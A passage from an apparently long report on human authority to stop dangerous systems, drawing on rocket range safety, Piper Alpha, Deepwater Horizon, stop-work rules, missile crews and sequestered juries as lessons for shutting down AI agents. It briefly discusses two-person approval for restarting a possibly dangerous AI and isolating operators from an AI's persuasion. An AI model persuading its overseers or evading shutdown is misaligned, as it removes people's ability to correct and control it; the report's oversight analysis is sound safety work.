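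During an autonomous flight, staff mainly need to know whether something has gone wrong and where the debris will land, so they can alert emergency services. Space Systems Command therefore sets lower standards for their equipment than for an officer's. An officer's display must update ten times a second, but an update every two and a half seconds is usually enough for staff monitoring an autonomous flight, and the data can be delayed by up to five seconds. Their monitoring equipment must be 97% reliable, compared with 99.9% for an officer's tracking. Staff with this equipment would have difficulty intervening if the software failed.

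Automation has also changed organisational isolation. The officer with the key worked for the range, but an autonomous system flies on the launch company's rocket, and the company may have built it. The independent check now comes mainly from the government staff who approve the rules and the system before launch. They have more time to make decisions than the officer did, but they cannot see what will happen during the launch.

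### Starship, April 2023

The first full test flight of SpaceX's Starship, on 20 April 2023, showed that an automatic system can correctly decide to destroy a rocket and still fail to do so promptly. The rocket left its planned path after launching from Texas, and its autonomous system issued a destruct command. The FAA (2023) wrote to SpaceX that Starship broke up only "after an unexpected delay". Fortune (2023) reported that Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, said the breakup had taken nearly a minute.

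The software had detected the problem and sent the command to end the flight, but the rocket kept flying. If the explosives were at fault, a human officer would have faced the same delay, even with two independent command links, because her command would have set off the same charges. Somebody has to test the last step of a shutdown under realistic conditions, since every channel may depend on it.

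SpaceX's licence covered only that one launch. The company investigated the failure under FAA supervision and listed 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the destruct system. Before launching again, it had to apply for a change to its licence and show that it had carried out those actions. The FAA decided whether launches could resume, under a procedure that existed before the accident.

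### Why people trusted the software

The officer's task was unusually easy to automate because it depended mainly on where the rocket was and where it would come down. Sensors can measure this, and a computer can compare it with lines on a map. Engineers had spent decades writing down criteria for human officers to judge danger, so the software did not need new ones. Each flight also lasts only minutes and leaves a record that engineers can check.

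The Space Force normally tests new ground equipment for its flight safety systems alongside the old equipment on real launches before relying on it. This lets engineers compare the two without making public safety depend on the new equipment. Even so, 17 years passed between the National Research Council's study and the first autonomous flight from these ranges, and the task was far narrower than the autonomous shutdown that OpenAI plans for its agents.

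The officer's freedom to act when the rules do not fit is the hardest part of the job to automate. Space Systems Command tells human officers to use "sound judgment" as well as the mission rules. Software can check whether a rocket has crossed a boundary or stopped sending data, but only if somebody anticipated the situation. A program written in 1986 on the assumption that loose boosters tumble might have let Challenger's boosters fly on, and nobody at a console could have destroyed them.

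## Offshore platforms: Piper Alpha and Deepwater Horizon

In two offshore disasters, people had to work out during a fire who could order a shutdown or disconnection, whereas everyone at a rocket range knows before lift-off who may end the flight. In 1988, managers on platforms near the burning Piper Alpha in the North Sea kept pumping oil while they waited to be told to stop. In 2010, the captain of the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, asked a colleague for permission to disconnect the rig from the well that was feeding the fire.

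### Why Piper Alpha's neighbours kept pumping

Piper Alpha stood about 120 miles north-east of Aberdeen, at the centre of a network of pipelines. Occidental Petroleum operated Piper and the neighbouring Claymore platform, and Texaco operated a third, Tartan. Connected pipelines carried their oil to a terminal in Orkney, and separate lines carried gas between the platforms.

On the evening of 6 July 1988 a pump on Piper Alpha failed, and the night shift apparently started the spare. Without these pumps, all three platforms would have had to shut down, according to Human Factors 101's *Piper Alpha*. The crew knew that the spare was out of service for maintenance, but did not know that the day shift had removed its safety valve and loosely covered the opening. Fuel leaked out and exploded. Of the 226 people on board, 165 died, and so did two rescuers.

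Macleod and Richardson, in *Piper Alpha*, give these approximate times for what followed.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:00 | First explosion; Piper loses its communications |
| 22:20 | The gas line from Tartan bursts |
| 22:40 | Tartan starts to shut down oil production |
| 22:50 | A gas line to a Total platform bursts |
| 23:00 | Claymore starts to shut down oil production |
| 23:20 | The gas line to Claymore bursts |

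Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, led the public inquiry. According to the Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), which condenses his report, the managers of the other platforms knew Piper had a problem but not how serious it was. They assumed somebody would tell them to shut down if necessary. But the explosion had destroyed Piper's radio room, so nobody there could tell them.

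Steve Rae, an electrician who survived by jumping off Piper, gave a harsher account at a workshop described in the National Academies' *The Piper Alpha and the Deepwater Horizon* (2018). He said that Claymore's manager chose to wait for permission from Occidental's emergency centre on shore, although Rae was not on Claymore and his version is second-hand. A manager who expects an instruction may take silence to mean he should carry on, whereas one who thinks he needs permission may already suspect that he should stop. In either case, the oil kept flowing because the managers had heard nothing.

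British law had made each installation manager responsible for safety on his own platform since 1971. The managers were less used to stopping production to protect another manager's platform, and had no training for it. Occidental's emergency centre could also give orders to Claymore but not to Tartan, which Texaco ran.

### What an earlier shutdown could have done

Macleod and Richardson conclude that shutting down the gas lines faster would almost certainly not have saved Piper Alpha. The line from Tartan alone held about 450 tonnes of gas, according to Sylvester-Evans's *Background to the Piper Alpha Tragedy* (1990), and the neighbouring platforms could not have released enough of it in time.

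Shutting down oil production on the other two platforms would probably have helped. An emergency valve on Piper seems not to have closed tightly, which let their oil flow back into Piper, spill onto the deck below and feed a fire beside the gas pipes. Sylvester-Evans calls this backflow only possible. If it did happen, their crews had less than 20 minutes to save Piper. It was lost once the first gas pipe burst, so shutting down at 22:30 instead of 22:40 would have achieved little.

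Twenty minutes is not long for a manager to contact an office on shore, describe a fire he can barely see and get an answer. He could have stopped pumping much sooner under a standing order to do so whenever Piper was on fire and its crew did not reply. Range safety officers use a similar rule for a rocket that nobody can track.

A shutdown would have cost far less than the disaster. Rae valued Piper's peak output of 320,000 barrels a day at $5 million, or roughly $15.60 a barrel. If a neighbouring platform produced 138,000 barrels a day, as Piper did on the day of the fire, and needed three days to recover from a shutdown, it would have delayed about $6.5 million of income. It could earn most of that later, since the oil stays in the ground. Sylvester-Evans put the losses from the disaster at more than £1 billion, then about $1.7 billion. A 1% chance of preventing those losses was worth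 $17 million, without counting the deaths.

### Command on Piper itself

The explosion had knocked out the loudspeakers, so Piper's own manager could not address the whole crew, but he also gave no useful orders to the people around him. Most of the crew had gathered in the accommodation block, as their training required, to wait for helicopters that could not land in the smoke. At least 81 people died there. Cullen concluded that fewer would have died if the manager had tried to lead them out. Rae said that the survivors lived because they ignored the procedures and found their own way to the sea.

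Some of the production staff were also new to their responsibilities because Occidental had temporarily promoted them. There had been no full-scale shutdown drill on Piper in the previous three years.

### The Deepwater Horizon's emergency disconnect

The Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned and operated by Transocean, floated above BP's Macondo well about 40 miles off Louisiana. Computer-controlled thrusters kept it in position. A pipe connected it to the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed. When someone pressed the emergency disconnect button, steel rams were supposed to cut the drill pipe and seal the well. The upper part of the stack would then unlatch, and the rig could move away.

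Two men shared command of the Deepwater Horizon. The offshore installation manager was in charge while the rig was connected to a well, and the master, or captain, was in charge when it was travelling or in an emergency. The two men therefore had to agree that an emergency had begun before either could be sure who was in command. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Explosion, Fire, Sinking* (2011) traces this arrangement to a clerical error by the Marshall Islands, where Transocean had registered the rig.

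On 20 April 2010 the drilling crew saw abnormal pressures from about 21:00. BP's internal investigation, published that September, gives more exact times than the Coast Guard for what followed. Drilling mud reached the rig floor at about 21:40, the first gas alarm sounded at 21:47 and the first explosion came at 21:49. The first attempt to disconnect was at about 21:56, nearly an hour after the first signs of trouble and nine minutes after the alarm.

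The subsea supervisor, who looked after the blowout preventer, came to the bridge and told the master he was disconnecting from the well. "No, calm down," the master replied, and said they were not disconnecting. The supervisor went to the control panel anyway. BP's well site leader, who was standing there, first told him the crew had closed the well, then told him to press the button. He pressed it, and the panel appeared to go through the right sequence, but the hydraulic power had failed and the signal never left the panel.

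The installation manager reached the bridge about five minutes later. The master asked him for permission to disconnect, received it and gave the order, but the supervisor answered that he had already pressed the button.

The request for permission therefore didn't delay the first attempt. The master's refusal might have delayed it, but the supervisor ignored him. The evidence for that refusal is testimony from May 2010, and the Coast Guard's summary of events mentions only the later request. The investigators found that the master had not known he could activate the disconnect himself, which would explain both the refusal and the request. Witnesses disagreed about whether the power failed before, between or after the two explosions.

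### Whether disconnecting sooner would have worked

The minutes lost on the bridge probably made no difference, because the explosions had already disabled the controls. For the button to have much chance of working, someone would have had to press it before 21:49, while the drilling crew were still trying to control the well and the bridge knew little about it.

Even then, the rams might not have sealed the well. Joint federal investigators found that the drill pipe had buckled and lay partly out of the rams' reach (Los Angeles Times, *BP, contractors violated safety rules, U.S. inquiry finds*, 2011). The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that the pipe had probably buckled in the first minutes of the blowout. If so, the crew would have had to disconnect almost as soon as they recognised the blowout. The crew did close the blowout preventer by hand, but oil and gas already above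 it kept rising and ignited (U.S. Chemical Safety Board, 2016). An earlier disconnect might have made the fire smaller, but it probably would not have prevented it.

The crew had less drastic options. They sent the flow from the well through a separator on the rig, and the pressure overwhelmed it. They could have tried to send the flow overboard instead, which the U.S. Coast Guard found might have kept much of the gas away from the rig. The bridge crew could also have shut down the engines when the gas alarms sounded, which might have prevented or delayed the explosion in the engine area. But nobody had trained them to decide when to do that, and the decision was hard to improvise because the rig could not hold its position above the well without its engines.

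The crew had also weakened their warning system. They routinely set some gas detectors to report to a control panel without sounding an alarm, so that false alarms would not wake people. Someone told the chief electrician that another system, which could automatically cut off electrical power if the ventilation safeguards failed, had "been in bypass for five years".

Production pressure may have made people slower to stop. The well was almost six weeks behind schedule and more than $58 million over budget, according to the presidential commission on the spill. Suppose a needless disconnect would have delayed the well by a week, at a cost of $1 million a day. By 2018 the disaster had cost BP about $70 billion, the National Academies workshop heard. The formula from the start of the report gives a threshold of 7/70,007, so disconnecting was worthwhile if the chance of disaster was more than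 about 1 in 10,000. But the men on the rig would have had to explain the $7 million, and would have received no credit for preventing a disaster.

### Putting one person in command

Cullen made 106 recommendations, and the British industry accepted them all. He wanted companies to choose installation managers partly for their ability to command, and to have them regularly practise emergency decisions, including when to evacuate. According to *Decision making in offshore emergencies*, managers need this practice because staff on a platform that may be more than 100 miles from the coast have to handle an emergency on their own, with ambiguous information and little time. British regulations of 1989 also required pipelines to have emergency valves close to each platform, so that it relied less on its neighbours to cut off the flow.

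The Coast Guard's investigators recommended that every drilling rig in American waters have one clearly designated person in charge, in normal operation and in an emergency. Under a 2013 rule from the offshore safety regulator, companies must likewise give one person on each installation "ultimate work authority" and make sure that everyone knows who it is, including when that person changes. In an emergency, that person may take whatever action they judge most effective, a power somewhat like a senior reactor operator's right to depart from the plant's licence.

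The same rule lets anyone on the installation stop work that creates an imminent danger. Whoever receives the instruction must obey it immediately. The work can resume only when the person with ultimate work authority, whom the company can identify in advance, decides that the danger has passed.

### The right to stop work

This right, usually called stop-work authority, already existed in Norwegian law. A safety representative elected by the workers could halt work that put people in immediate danger until the authorities decided whether it could continue, and was not liable for the employer's losses. Tombs (1990) complained in *Piper Alpha* that British offshore workers had no comparable formal right when Piper exploded.

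Individual workers could still refuse a job. Tombs repeats a former Occidental safety manager's claim that a welder on Piper smelled gas the day before the disaster and would not light his torch. A safety officer eventually excused him from the job. Occidental's press office said reports of gas leaks had reached a foreman on the platform but not the managers on shore. The refusal may have protected the welder that day, but it did not make anyone stop production to look for a leak.

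Stopping your own task is much simpler than shutting down a plant, as a fire at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, showed. On 6 August 2012 an operator found a leaking pipe in the crude oil unit. Staff and firefighters spent more than two hours trying to find the exact source of the leak while the unit kept running. Then the pipe burst, and a cloud of vapour surrounded 19 workers before it caught fire. All of them survived, but about 15,000 people in nearby communities sought medical treatment over the following weeks.

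Chevron had already given every employee stop-work authority. The Chemical Safety Board's investigators noted that company surveys in 2008 and 2010 had found some employees reluctant to use it. Having managers and specialists at the leak probably increased this reluctance, because a junior worker could easily assume that someone better informed had decided the unit was safe to run.

California responded with a rule for refineries that took effect in October 2017. It separates three powers:

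- Any worker, including a contractor's, may refuse a task that could reasonably result in death or serious injury.
- Any worker may recommend to the operator in charge of a unit that it shut down partly or completely.
- The qualified operator in charge may order the shutdown.

The rule leaves the decision to shut down a refinery unit to the operator, which makes sense because a visiting welder may not know how to do it safely. It also protects operators better than a general company policy does, because the law now names them as the people who may decide. But the operator does not have to accept a recommendation, so a worker who sees the danger first still has to convince someone who may be under pressure to keep the unit running. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for junior AI staff goes further by letting them start a pause themselves.

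### How often workers use it

Nobody seems to have good figures for how often workers stop a dangerous process when they should. The best-known figure is for a milder intervention, speaking up about unsafe acts. Ragain and colleagues (2011) surveyed more than 2,600 employees, who reported speaking up about only around two in five of the unsafe acts they saw at work. Many stayed silent because they expected the other person to become angry or defensive, or thought it would make no difference. The researchers worked for a company that sells training in how to intervene. The true share could be lower, since people may remember their own behaviour too kindly.

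Fear of managers can also discourage a shutdown. A few weeks before the Deepwater Horizon exploded, consultants surveyed its crew at Transocean's request. They rated the rig as relatively strong in many aspects of safety, but 46% of the crew members surveyed thought some colleagues feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to the presidential commission. That figure reflects beliefs about colleagues, and it concerns reporting a hazard, which is easier than halting an expensive operation.

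Contractors have more reason to keep quiet, because a client can choose not to hire them again. Tombs noted that Occidental employed only 37 of the crew on Piper and that North Sea workers feared losing future work if they raised safety problems. The right to stop a job does little for such workers unless it also protects their next contract.

Social pressure can be as effective as a threat in keeping a crew from raising an alarm. Executives from BP and Transocean were touring the Deepwater Horizon on the evening of the blowout. Coast Guard investigators thought the visitors' presence might explain why the crew failed to sound the general alarm after two gas detectors went off. A senior member of the drilling crew admitted that he would have been on the drill floor during important tests if he had not been showing the visitors around.

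Workers may also use the right without anyone recording it. Havinga and colleagues (2021) argued in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* that crews rarely face a simple choice between stopping and carrying on, and more often change how they do the job. A crew that waits for the wind to drop may not record the wait as a stop, so a low number of recorded stops does not prove that workers are afraid to stop work. But adjusting the work does not help when the whole plant needs to be shut down, and the people who could do that have little experience of it.

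### Toyota's cord

Line stops are routine at Toyota. A worker who notices a loose part or falls behind pulls a cord, which lights a lamp and calls the team leader. According to Liker's *The Toyota Way* (2004), the leader has until the car reaches the next workstation, perhaps 15 to 30 seconds, to solve the problem or cancel the stop. Otherwise, that section of the line stops automatically. Small stocks of cars between sections let the rest of the plant keep working for several minutes.

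In a Harvard case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Mishina (1992) reported that the average worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift, and that typically one of those pulls stopped the line. The leader dealt with the other problems without a stop. A needless pull takes a few seconds of the leader's time, and nobody has to prove that the problem was serious. The worker also doesn't need to judge whether it justifies stopping the line, because the leader decides that, and the line stops if the leader is too slow.

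Workers at a plant like this learn from experience that they can stop the line without getting into trouble. Offshore crews could not learn this during production because real shutdowns were rare and expensive, so they depended on drills. On the Deepwater Horizon, fire drills took place at the same time each week, and the drilling crew was excused from them. The people on board never practised for a blowout that would force everyone to abandon the rig.

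## Missile launch crews

American missile officers work in pairs underground, and their task is to launch nuclear missiles if they receive a valid order. The U.S. Department of Defense says no crew has ever received one. Unlike the crew of the Deepwater Horizon, the officers constantly practise for the worst emergency they could face. Their case is useful for learning how to staff a post day and night for decades, and how isolation and monotony affect the people in it. It is a poor guide to when people should stop a dangerous system, because the officers do not judge whether a launch is wise.

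### Twenty-four hours underground

The Air Force keeps about 400 Minuteman III missiles ready to launch from three bases: Malmstrom in Montana, Minot in North Dakota and F.E. Warren in Wyoming. Each base has 15 underground control rooms, or capsules, and two officers in each watch over ten silos miles away. *Identifying Key Workplace Stressors Affecting Twentieth Air Force* (Hardison, Rhodes and colleagues, 2014), a RAND study of the force that runs the missiles, describes a shift, called an alert, as it was in early 2013.

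1. The crew meets at the base at about 7 a.m. for briefings on weather, maintenance and threats.
2. They drive to the site, which takes between 30 minutes and three hours in good weather.
3. Guards check them, and they go down by lift, relieve the previous crew and close the blast door.
4. They stay for 24 hours, or longer if snow delays the next crew.
5. They drive back and finish their paperwork.

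The whole trip took about 32 hours, followed by about 12 hours of compulsory rest. Officers normally did eight alerts a month, for a total of 256 hours, or about 59 a week. They also had three training sessions, tests and a simulator exercise each month. Both the weekly total and the length of a single alert would normally exceed the limits for reactor operators.

Missile officers can stay so long partly because they are allowed to take turns sleeping in the capsule's single bunk. They don't sleep well, in part because the officer on watch has to wake the other for tasks that need both of them. Jean (2025), in *Inside An F.E. Warren Air Force Base Secret Underground Missile Bunker*, also found that only a thin curtain separated the sleeper from the controls, where alarms went off at all hours.

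Location, schedule and secrecy also isolate the officers socially. They are not allowed to bring phones or personal computers, and they cannot discuss much of their work at home. In *Inside the Capsule*, one lieutenant told Caldwell that his niece had been born without his knowing.

### A week in the field

The Air Force has changed the schedule several times. In 2007 it introduced three-person, 72-hour shifts, which reduced travel. It later returned to two-person, 24-hour shifts because the benefits had not outweighed the risks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Shift Model for Missileers*. A captain quoted by F.E. Warren Air Force Base expected less mental fatigue on the shorter shift and welcomed having the same partner every time. But crews on that shift could no longer go up to see their colleagues above ground.

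For most of the force's history, an officer spent one day on alert, travelled back the next and had the third off, though training often took up the day off. Martin's *ICBM Deployments* describes the three-week cycle that replaced this pattern at Minot in March 2020, during the pandemic. A whole squadron spends one week in the field, one week recovering at home and one week preparing to go out again. The same guards go with it each time. Malmstrom and F.E. Warren have also moved to squadron deployments.

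At F.E. Warren, four officers share each capsule during the field week, and the two pairs alternate every 24 hours, according to Air Force Global Strike Command. The pair above ground can exercise, study or train. Each pair therefore does three or four alerts every three weeks, or about five a month instead of eight. One lieutenant told Jean that he had done over 300 alerts after five years, which is also about five a month if he was counting shifts.

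With three squadrons taking turns, each capsule needs 12 officers, or six for each seat, compared with five for each seat under the five-crew rota at a nuclear plant. Missile officers can now plan months ahead, but parents have to arrange a full week of childcare every three weeks. Martin, who writes for the base's public affairs office, presents the change as a clear improvement but quotes a captain who says views are mixed.

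### Why a launch takes two people

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or its controls, and a launch takes two authorised people acting together. A launch order reaches the capsule as a coded message, which both officers check against authentication codes from a safe that neither can open alone. A match shows that the order came from someone with the authority to give it, but not that it is sensible. The officers then turn their keys at the same moment, at switches too far apart for one person to turn both. Normally a second crew in another capsule must do the same.

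The two-person rule affects a stop very differently from a launch. Suppose each of two operators would stop a system with probability 0.9 in a real emergency and 0.01 by mistake when the system is harmless. If both must act, the probabilities multiply. If either may act, the stop fails only when neither does.

| | One operator | Both must act | Either may act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops a dangerous system | 0.9 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 | 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 |
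| Stops a harmless system | 0.01 | 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199 |

Requiring both operators to act nearly eliminates false stops but raises missed stops from 10% with a single operator to 19%. Letting either operator act alone cuts missed stops to 1% but roughly doubles false stops.

The better rule depends on the probability of danger, p, and on the costs of a missed stop, L, and a false one, C. Compared with requiring both operators, letting either act prevents 0.18 missed stops per dangerous case and adds 0.0198 false stops per harmless one. It is cheaper overall when

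0.18 × pL > 0.0198 × (1 − p)C.

If 1% of alerts are real, this holds whenever a missed stop does more than about 11 times as much harm as a false one. Most of the emergencies described so far easily meet that condition.

The two-person rule suits actions that are dangerous to take, such as launching a missile or restarting an AI system that may still be dangerous. If two reviewers would each wrongly approve such a restart 10% of the time, and their errors are independent, requiring both to agree cuts the risk to 1%. One overcautious reviewer can hold up a safe restart, but this usually causes only a delay.

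These figures assume that the two people make mistakes independently, which is unlikely if they have had the same training, look at the same screen and are equally tired. If they always reacted alike, the figures would be 0.9 and 0.01 under either rule, the same as for one person.

### Screening the crews

The Personnel Reliability Program is supposed to keep unreliable people away from nuclear weapons. Before candidates start, officials review their medical, security and personnel records, and a commander interviews them. Candidates must also be willing to work with nuclear weapons.

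The screening continues for as long as they do the job. Staff have to report anything that might make them or a colleague less reliable. They are automatically suspended after a new prescription or a visit to an emergency room, until a military doctor reviews the case and an official clears them to return. This can take hours or weeks.

People told Hardison and colleagues that a suspension could feel like a punishment, though it is not meant as one. Suspended staff sometimes had to clean bathrooms or work beside people who were being disciplined for drunk driving. Their colleagues lost days off to cover for them. One man put off seeing a doctor about abdominal pain that turned out to have a life-threatening cause. Another needed marriage counselling but was ashamed to tell his commander. Others reportedly invented problems to get out of work.

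A programme that depends on people reporting their own problems needs enough spare staff that a report causes little disruption. The Air Force has since abolished some local rules that it thought defeated the programme's purpose.

It is unclear how well the screening works. The missile force had 129% more courts-martial per person than the Air Force as a whole in 2011 and 145% more in 2012, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missileer Burnout?*. Hardison and colleagues point out that demographics or stricter enforcement might explain the higher rates of misconduct. Even so, one would expect people who passed such a screening to behave better than average.

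### What was wearing people out

Between December 2012 and February 2013, Hardison and colleagues at RAND held discussions with 112 military staff and 15 spouses, who also filled in questionnaires. The launch officers averaged 4.4 out of 7 on the burnout scale, where a score of 4 or more indicated burnout. The Associated Press reported the burnout findings in November 2013.

Other staff worked at the same remote sites, so their complaints can be compared with those of the launch crews. The first two rows of the table are scores out of 7, and the others show agreement on a scale from 1 to 5.

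| | Launch officers | Junior guards | Cooks | Maintenance team chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnout | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 2.8 |
| Stress | 5.8 | 4.7 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| I have to be perfect | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.2 | 4.6 |
| I am often really bored | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| I get too little sleep at the site | 4.2 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 2.1 |
| Complaining to my supervisor would be bad | 4.4 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| I will have worse job opportunities after leaving | 4.1 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 2.9 |

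Boredom does not seem necessary for burnout, because the cooks were burnt out but rarely bored. Pressure to be perfect was high in every group, so it cannot by itself explain why the maintenance chiefs coped so much better. They were under considerable stress too, but they rated their enjoyment of the work 4.1 out of 5, compared with the launch officers' 2.4.

The launch officers differed most from the others in their fear of complaining and their poor career prospects. Isolation seems to have bothered them relatively little. In their written comments, 12 of the 13 officers raised leadership and culture and 11 raised staffing, but only two mentioned time away from home, compared with 13 of the 15 spouses. Families may therefore bear much of the burden of isolation.

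These comparisons are only suggestive. The groups were small, with 13 launch officers, 20 guards, eight maintenance chiefs and no more than six cooks, and people chose whether to take part. The burnout scale includes a question about difficulty sleeping, so it will partly reflect poor sleep whatever the cause. The questionnaire also cannot separate the effects of working in the capsule from those of the rest of the officers' job, because nobody did the same work above ground.

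False alarms add to the monotony. A guard at F.E. Warren told Jean she dealt with at least 10 to 15 security alerts in a week, mostly because of a stray cat. The guards put on armour and take their weapons every time, because the Air Force worries they will otherwise become complacent.

### The cheating at Malmstrom

Investigators looking into illegal drugs found test answers on the phones of missile officers at Malmstrom. By March 2014 the case involved 100 officers. In its account of the results, U.S. Air Force's *Defense Department Press Briefing by Senior Air Force Officials* (2014), the service said that it had reviewed 88 cases and substantiated 79. The cheating went back as far as November 2011. Breaking Defense's *Malmstrom Commander Resigns; Two Senior Officers, 7 Others Fired* gives a breakdown:

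- 28 officers both sent and received answers.
- Four only sent them.
- 39 received them, nine of them after asking.
- Three asked but got nothing.
- Five knew about the cheating and did not report it.

Roughly two in five of Malmstrom's approximately 200 missile officers were involved in the cheating. The two-person rule assumes that each officer is an independent check on the other, but many of these officers had the same reasons to cheat and to keep quiet about it.

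According to the Air Force, none of the officers needed the answers to pass. They took three tests a month, each with about 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%. But commanders pressed for 100%, and scores sometimes decided who got promoted, so competent officers were punished for bad luck. An officer with a 99% chance of answering each question correctly would get all 90 right in only about 40% of months (0.99⁹⁰ ≈ 0.40), and her chance of a perfect year would be about 1 in 50,000. She would still pass nearly every test, because each one allowed three mistakes.

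The general who led the investigation called the "zero defect" culture unrealistic, according to the Center for Public Integrity. His report also found that leaders had sent "conflicting messages", demanding integrity and high scores while tacitly condoning some rule-bending (Washington Examiner's *Nuke test cheating linked to flawed leadership*). The same leaders supervised the crews so closely that officers called their commanders for permission to make decisions they were authorized to make themselves. An officer with that habit would probably be slow to use stop authority.

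The testing culture does not fully explain the cheating. Four officers ran the ring, and three of them were also under investigation for drugs. The Air Force said it found no cheating at the other two bases, but it relied there mainly on interviews and on asking crews to report what they knew. Since all three bases had the same culture, this finding is weak evidence that crews at the other two were honest.

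The Air Force removed nine leaders at Malmstrom for poor oversight, although none had taken part in the cheating, and the base's missile commander resigned. Officers who remained on duty had to do ten alerts a month instead of eight, according to F.E. Warren Air Force Base, and crews from elsewhere helped out. A rota with just enough people could not have covered for the officers taken off duty.

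### The reforms

The Air Force began recording test results only as pass or fail. It planned to evaluate crews every 17 months, as it does with pilots, using written tests, simulated emergencies and observation of a real shift. Crews would also memorise a short list of actions they must be able to carry out under any stress. Commanders were to let crews make more decisions themselves.

A wider review collected nearly 2,000 surveys, interviewed 835 people and produced almost 400 proposals. That year the Air Force set aside $19 million for work that included refurbishing the capsules, and it considered badges, medals and extra pay. These measures addressed the complaints about recognition and careers more directly than they addressed the isolation, which is hard to remove from a job in a sealed capsule.

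The pass/fail rule removed an obvious reason to cheat, but it is harder to judge whether burnout fell. Crews still complained of poor sleep in 2025, and Caldwell writes that many officers are assigned to the job rather than drawn to it. In the RAND study, the managers who looked after the buildings above the capsules were all volunteers, and they reported the least stress of any group. Their work was different, but it seems sensible to ask for volunteers before assigning anyone to such a post.

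### Cancer among missile staff

Former missile officers have worried that the job gave them cancer. The possible causes are contaminants at the sites, not isolation or long shifts. The Air Force began a large study, and its findings have changed as more data came in.

Early results in 2024 showed higher rates of breast and prostate cancer among missile staff, but by October the difference was no longer significant, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Update to Study Finds No Higher Cancer Rates in Missile Community*. In January 2025 the Air Force reported that missile staff were less likely to die of cancer than its other personnel. That could be partly because medical screening keeps some unhealthy people out of the job.

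An independent group, the Torchlight Initiative, reported in April 2025 that service members in its registry had developed blood cancers at younger ages than the wider population (*Cancer Risk at Air Force Missiles Sites Low 'But Not Zero'* (2025)). This doesn't establish a higher risk, because people who are ill have more reason to join such a registry and military staff are younger than the general population.

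In March 2026 the Air Force reported more testicular cancer and Hodgkin lymphoma in its missile occupations than in its other occupations (Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Missile Cancer Study Finds Increased Rate of Two Cancers*). Air Force Medicine says that neither cancer is typically associated with workplace exposure in adulthood. A study that examines many cancers may find a few differences by chance, but the result has changed twice in two years, which is a good reason to keep collecting data.

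### Stanislav Petrov

A launch crew can check who sent an order but not whether the attack that prompted it is real. That check falls partly to the people who watch for incoming missiles. On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the command centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites when the computer reported an American attack. The National Park Service's *Stanislav Petrov* notes that tensions were high because the Soviet military had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier.

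Petrov had learned to expect hundreds of missiles in a real attack, but the computer showed only a handful, and radar had not confirmed them. He told his superiors the alarm was false, and he was right. To see why the small number mattered, suppose a real attack would begin with a handful of missiles one time in 100, while a faulty system would show a handful half the time. A handful would then be 50 times as likely with a fault as with an attack.

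Historians have little reason to doubt Petrov's account of what he did, but they disagree about whether he prevented a nuclear war. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command and a former American launch officer, thought that Soviet leaders with only minutes to decide would have retaliated. Pavel Podvig argues on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2022), that the Soviet Union planned to wait for nuclear explosions on its territory before launching anything. The computer also sent its alarm up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher command centres would have assessed it. He thinks they would at most have issued a preliminary order to prepare the forces.

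Podvig still thinks Petrov showed courage. The system's designers were proud that a computer made the assessment, and Petrov had to insist that the computer was wrong without knowing what his superiors would do if he stayed silent.

Petrov was right to want strong evidence, because acting on a false alarm, unlike a needless reactor trip, could have been catastrophic.

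## Sequestered juries and polar stations

Sequestration shields jurors from outside influence, much as contact isolation would shield operators from an AI's persuasion. Polar crews are isolated only because their stations are remote, so their experience mainly shows the harms of isolation.

### Why courts sequester juries, and how rarely

A court that sequesters a jury keeps the jurors together, usually in a hotel, under guard and away from reporters and other outsiders. It may do so for the whole trial or only for the deliberations. Welty's *Jury Sequestration* describes partial sequestration as an option in North Carolina, where jurors sleep at home and stay together only during the trial day.

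Judges generally sequester a jury for one of two reasons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Despite Perks, Sequestration Is a Gilded Cage, Jurors Say* (1995). The first is publicity, because newspapers may print information that the judge has kept out of the trial. The second is safety. In 1993 a federal judge sequestered the jury trying the police officers who had beaten Rodney King, because an earlier acquittal had set off riots.

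Tom Munsterman of the National Center for State Courts told the Los Angeles Times (1995) he would be surprised if 100 of the 150,000 American jury trials held each year, or one in 1,500, involved sequestration. Welty mentions a later study that put the share at 24%, but he suspects it defined sequestration very broadly. His impression is that courts hardly ever do it. The center advises courts to sequester juries only in the most serious cases and for as short a time as possible.

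Courts rarely sequester juries, partly because it is expensive and partly because jurors find it hard. The National Center for State Courts' *Through the Eyes of the Juror* (1998) surveyed more than 1,300 judges, jurors and people who reported for jury duty but never sat on a case. About a third of those who reported for duty said it had caused them some stress. Judges rated sequestration for a whole trial as the second most stressful part of jury service, at 3.06 on a scale from 0 to 4. This rating is second-hand, and most judges have rarely seen a sequestered jury.

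### The Simpson jury

In 1995 O. J. Simpson, a former American football star, stood trial in Los Angeles for murdering his ex-wife, Nicole Brown Simpson, and her friend Ronald Goldman. Judge Lance Ito sequestered the jurors because of the enormous publicity. They spent 266 days in sequestration, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Simpson Verdicts*.

Sheriff's deputies removed the televisions, radios and telephones from the hotel rooms. Law & Crime reports that jurors also could not lock their doors, walk anywhere alone or make a phone call without a deputy listening. They could watch only court-approved films.

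By April the arrangement was close to collapse. Jeanette Harris, a juror Ito had just dismissed, said that the jury was dividing along racial lines and that deputies were encouraging it. Ito questioned all 18 remaining jurors and alternates, who replace jurors who leave. The Los Angeles Times' *Three Deputies Reassigned From Simpson Jury Detail* (1995) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the panel members described no misconduct by one another but that several repeated the complaints about the deputies. One woman asked to leave "because I can't take it anymore". To restore harmony, Ito had three deputies reassigned.

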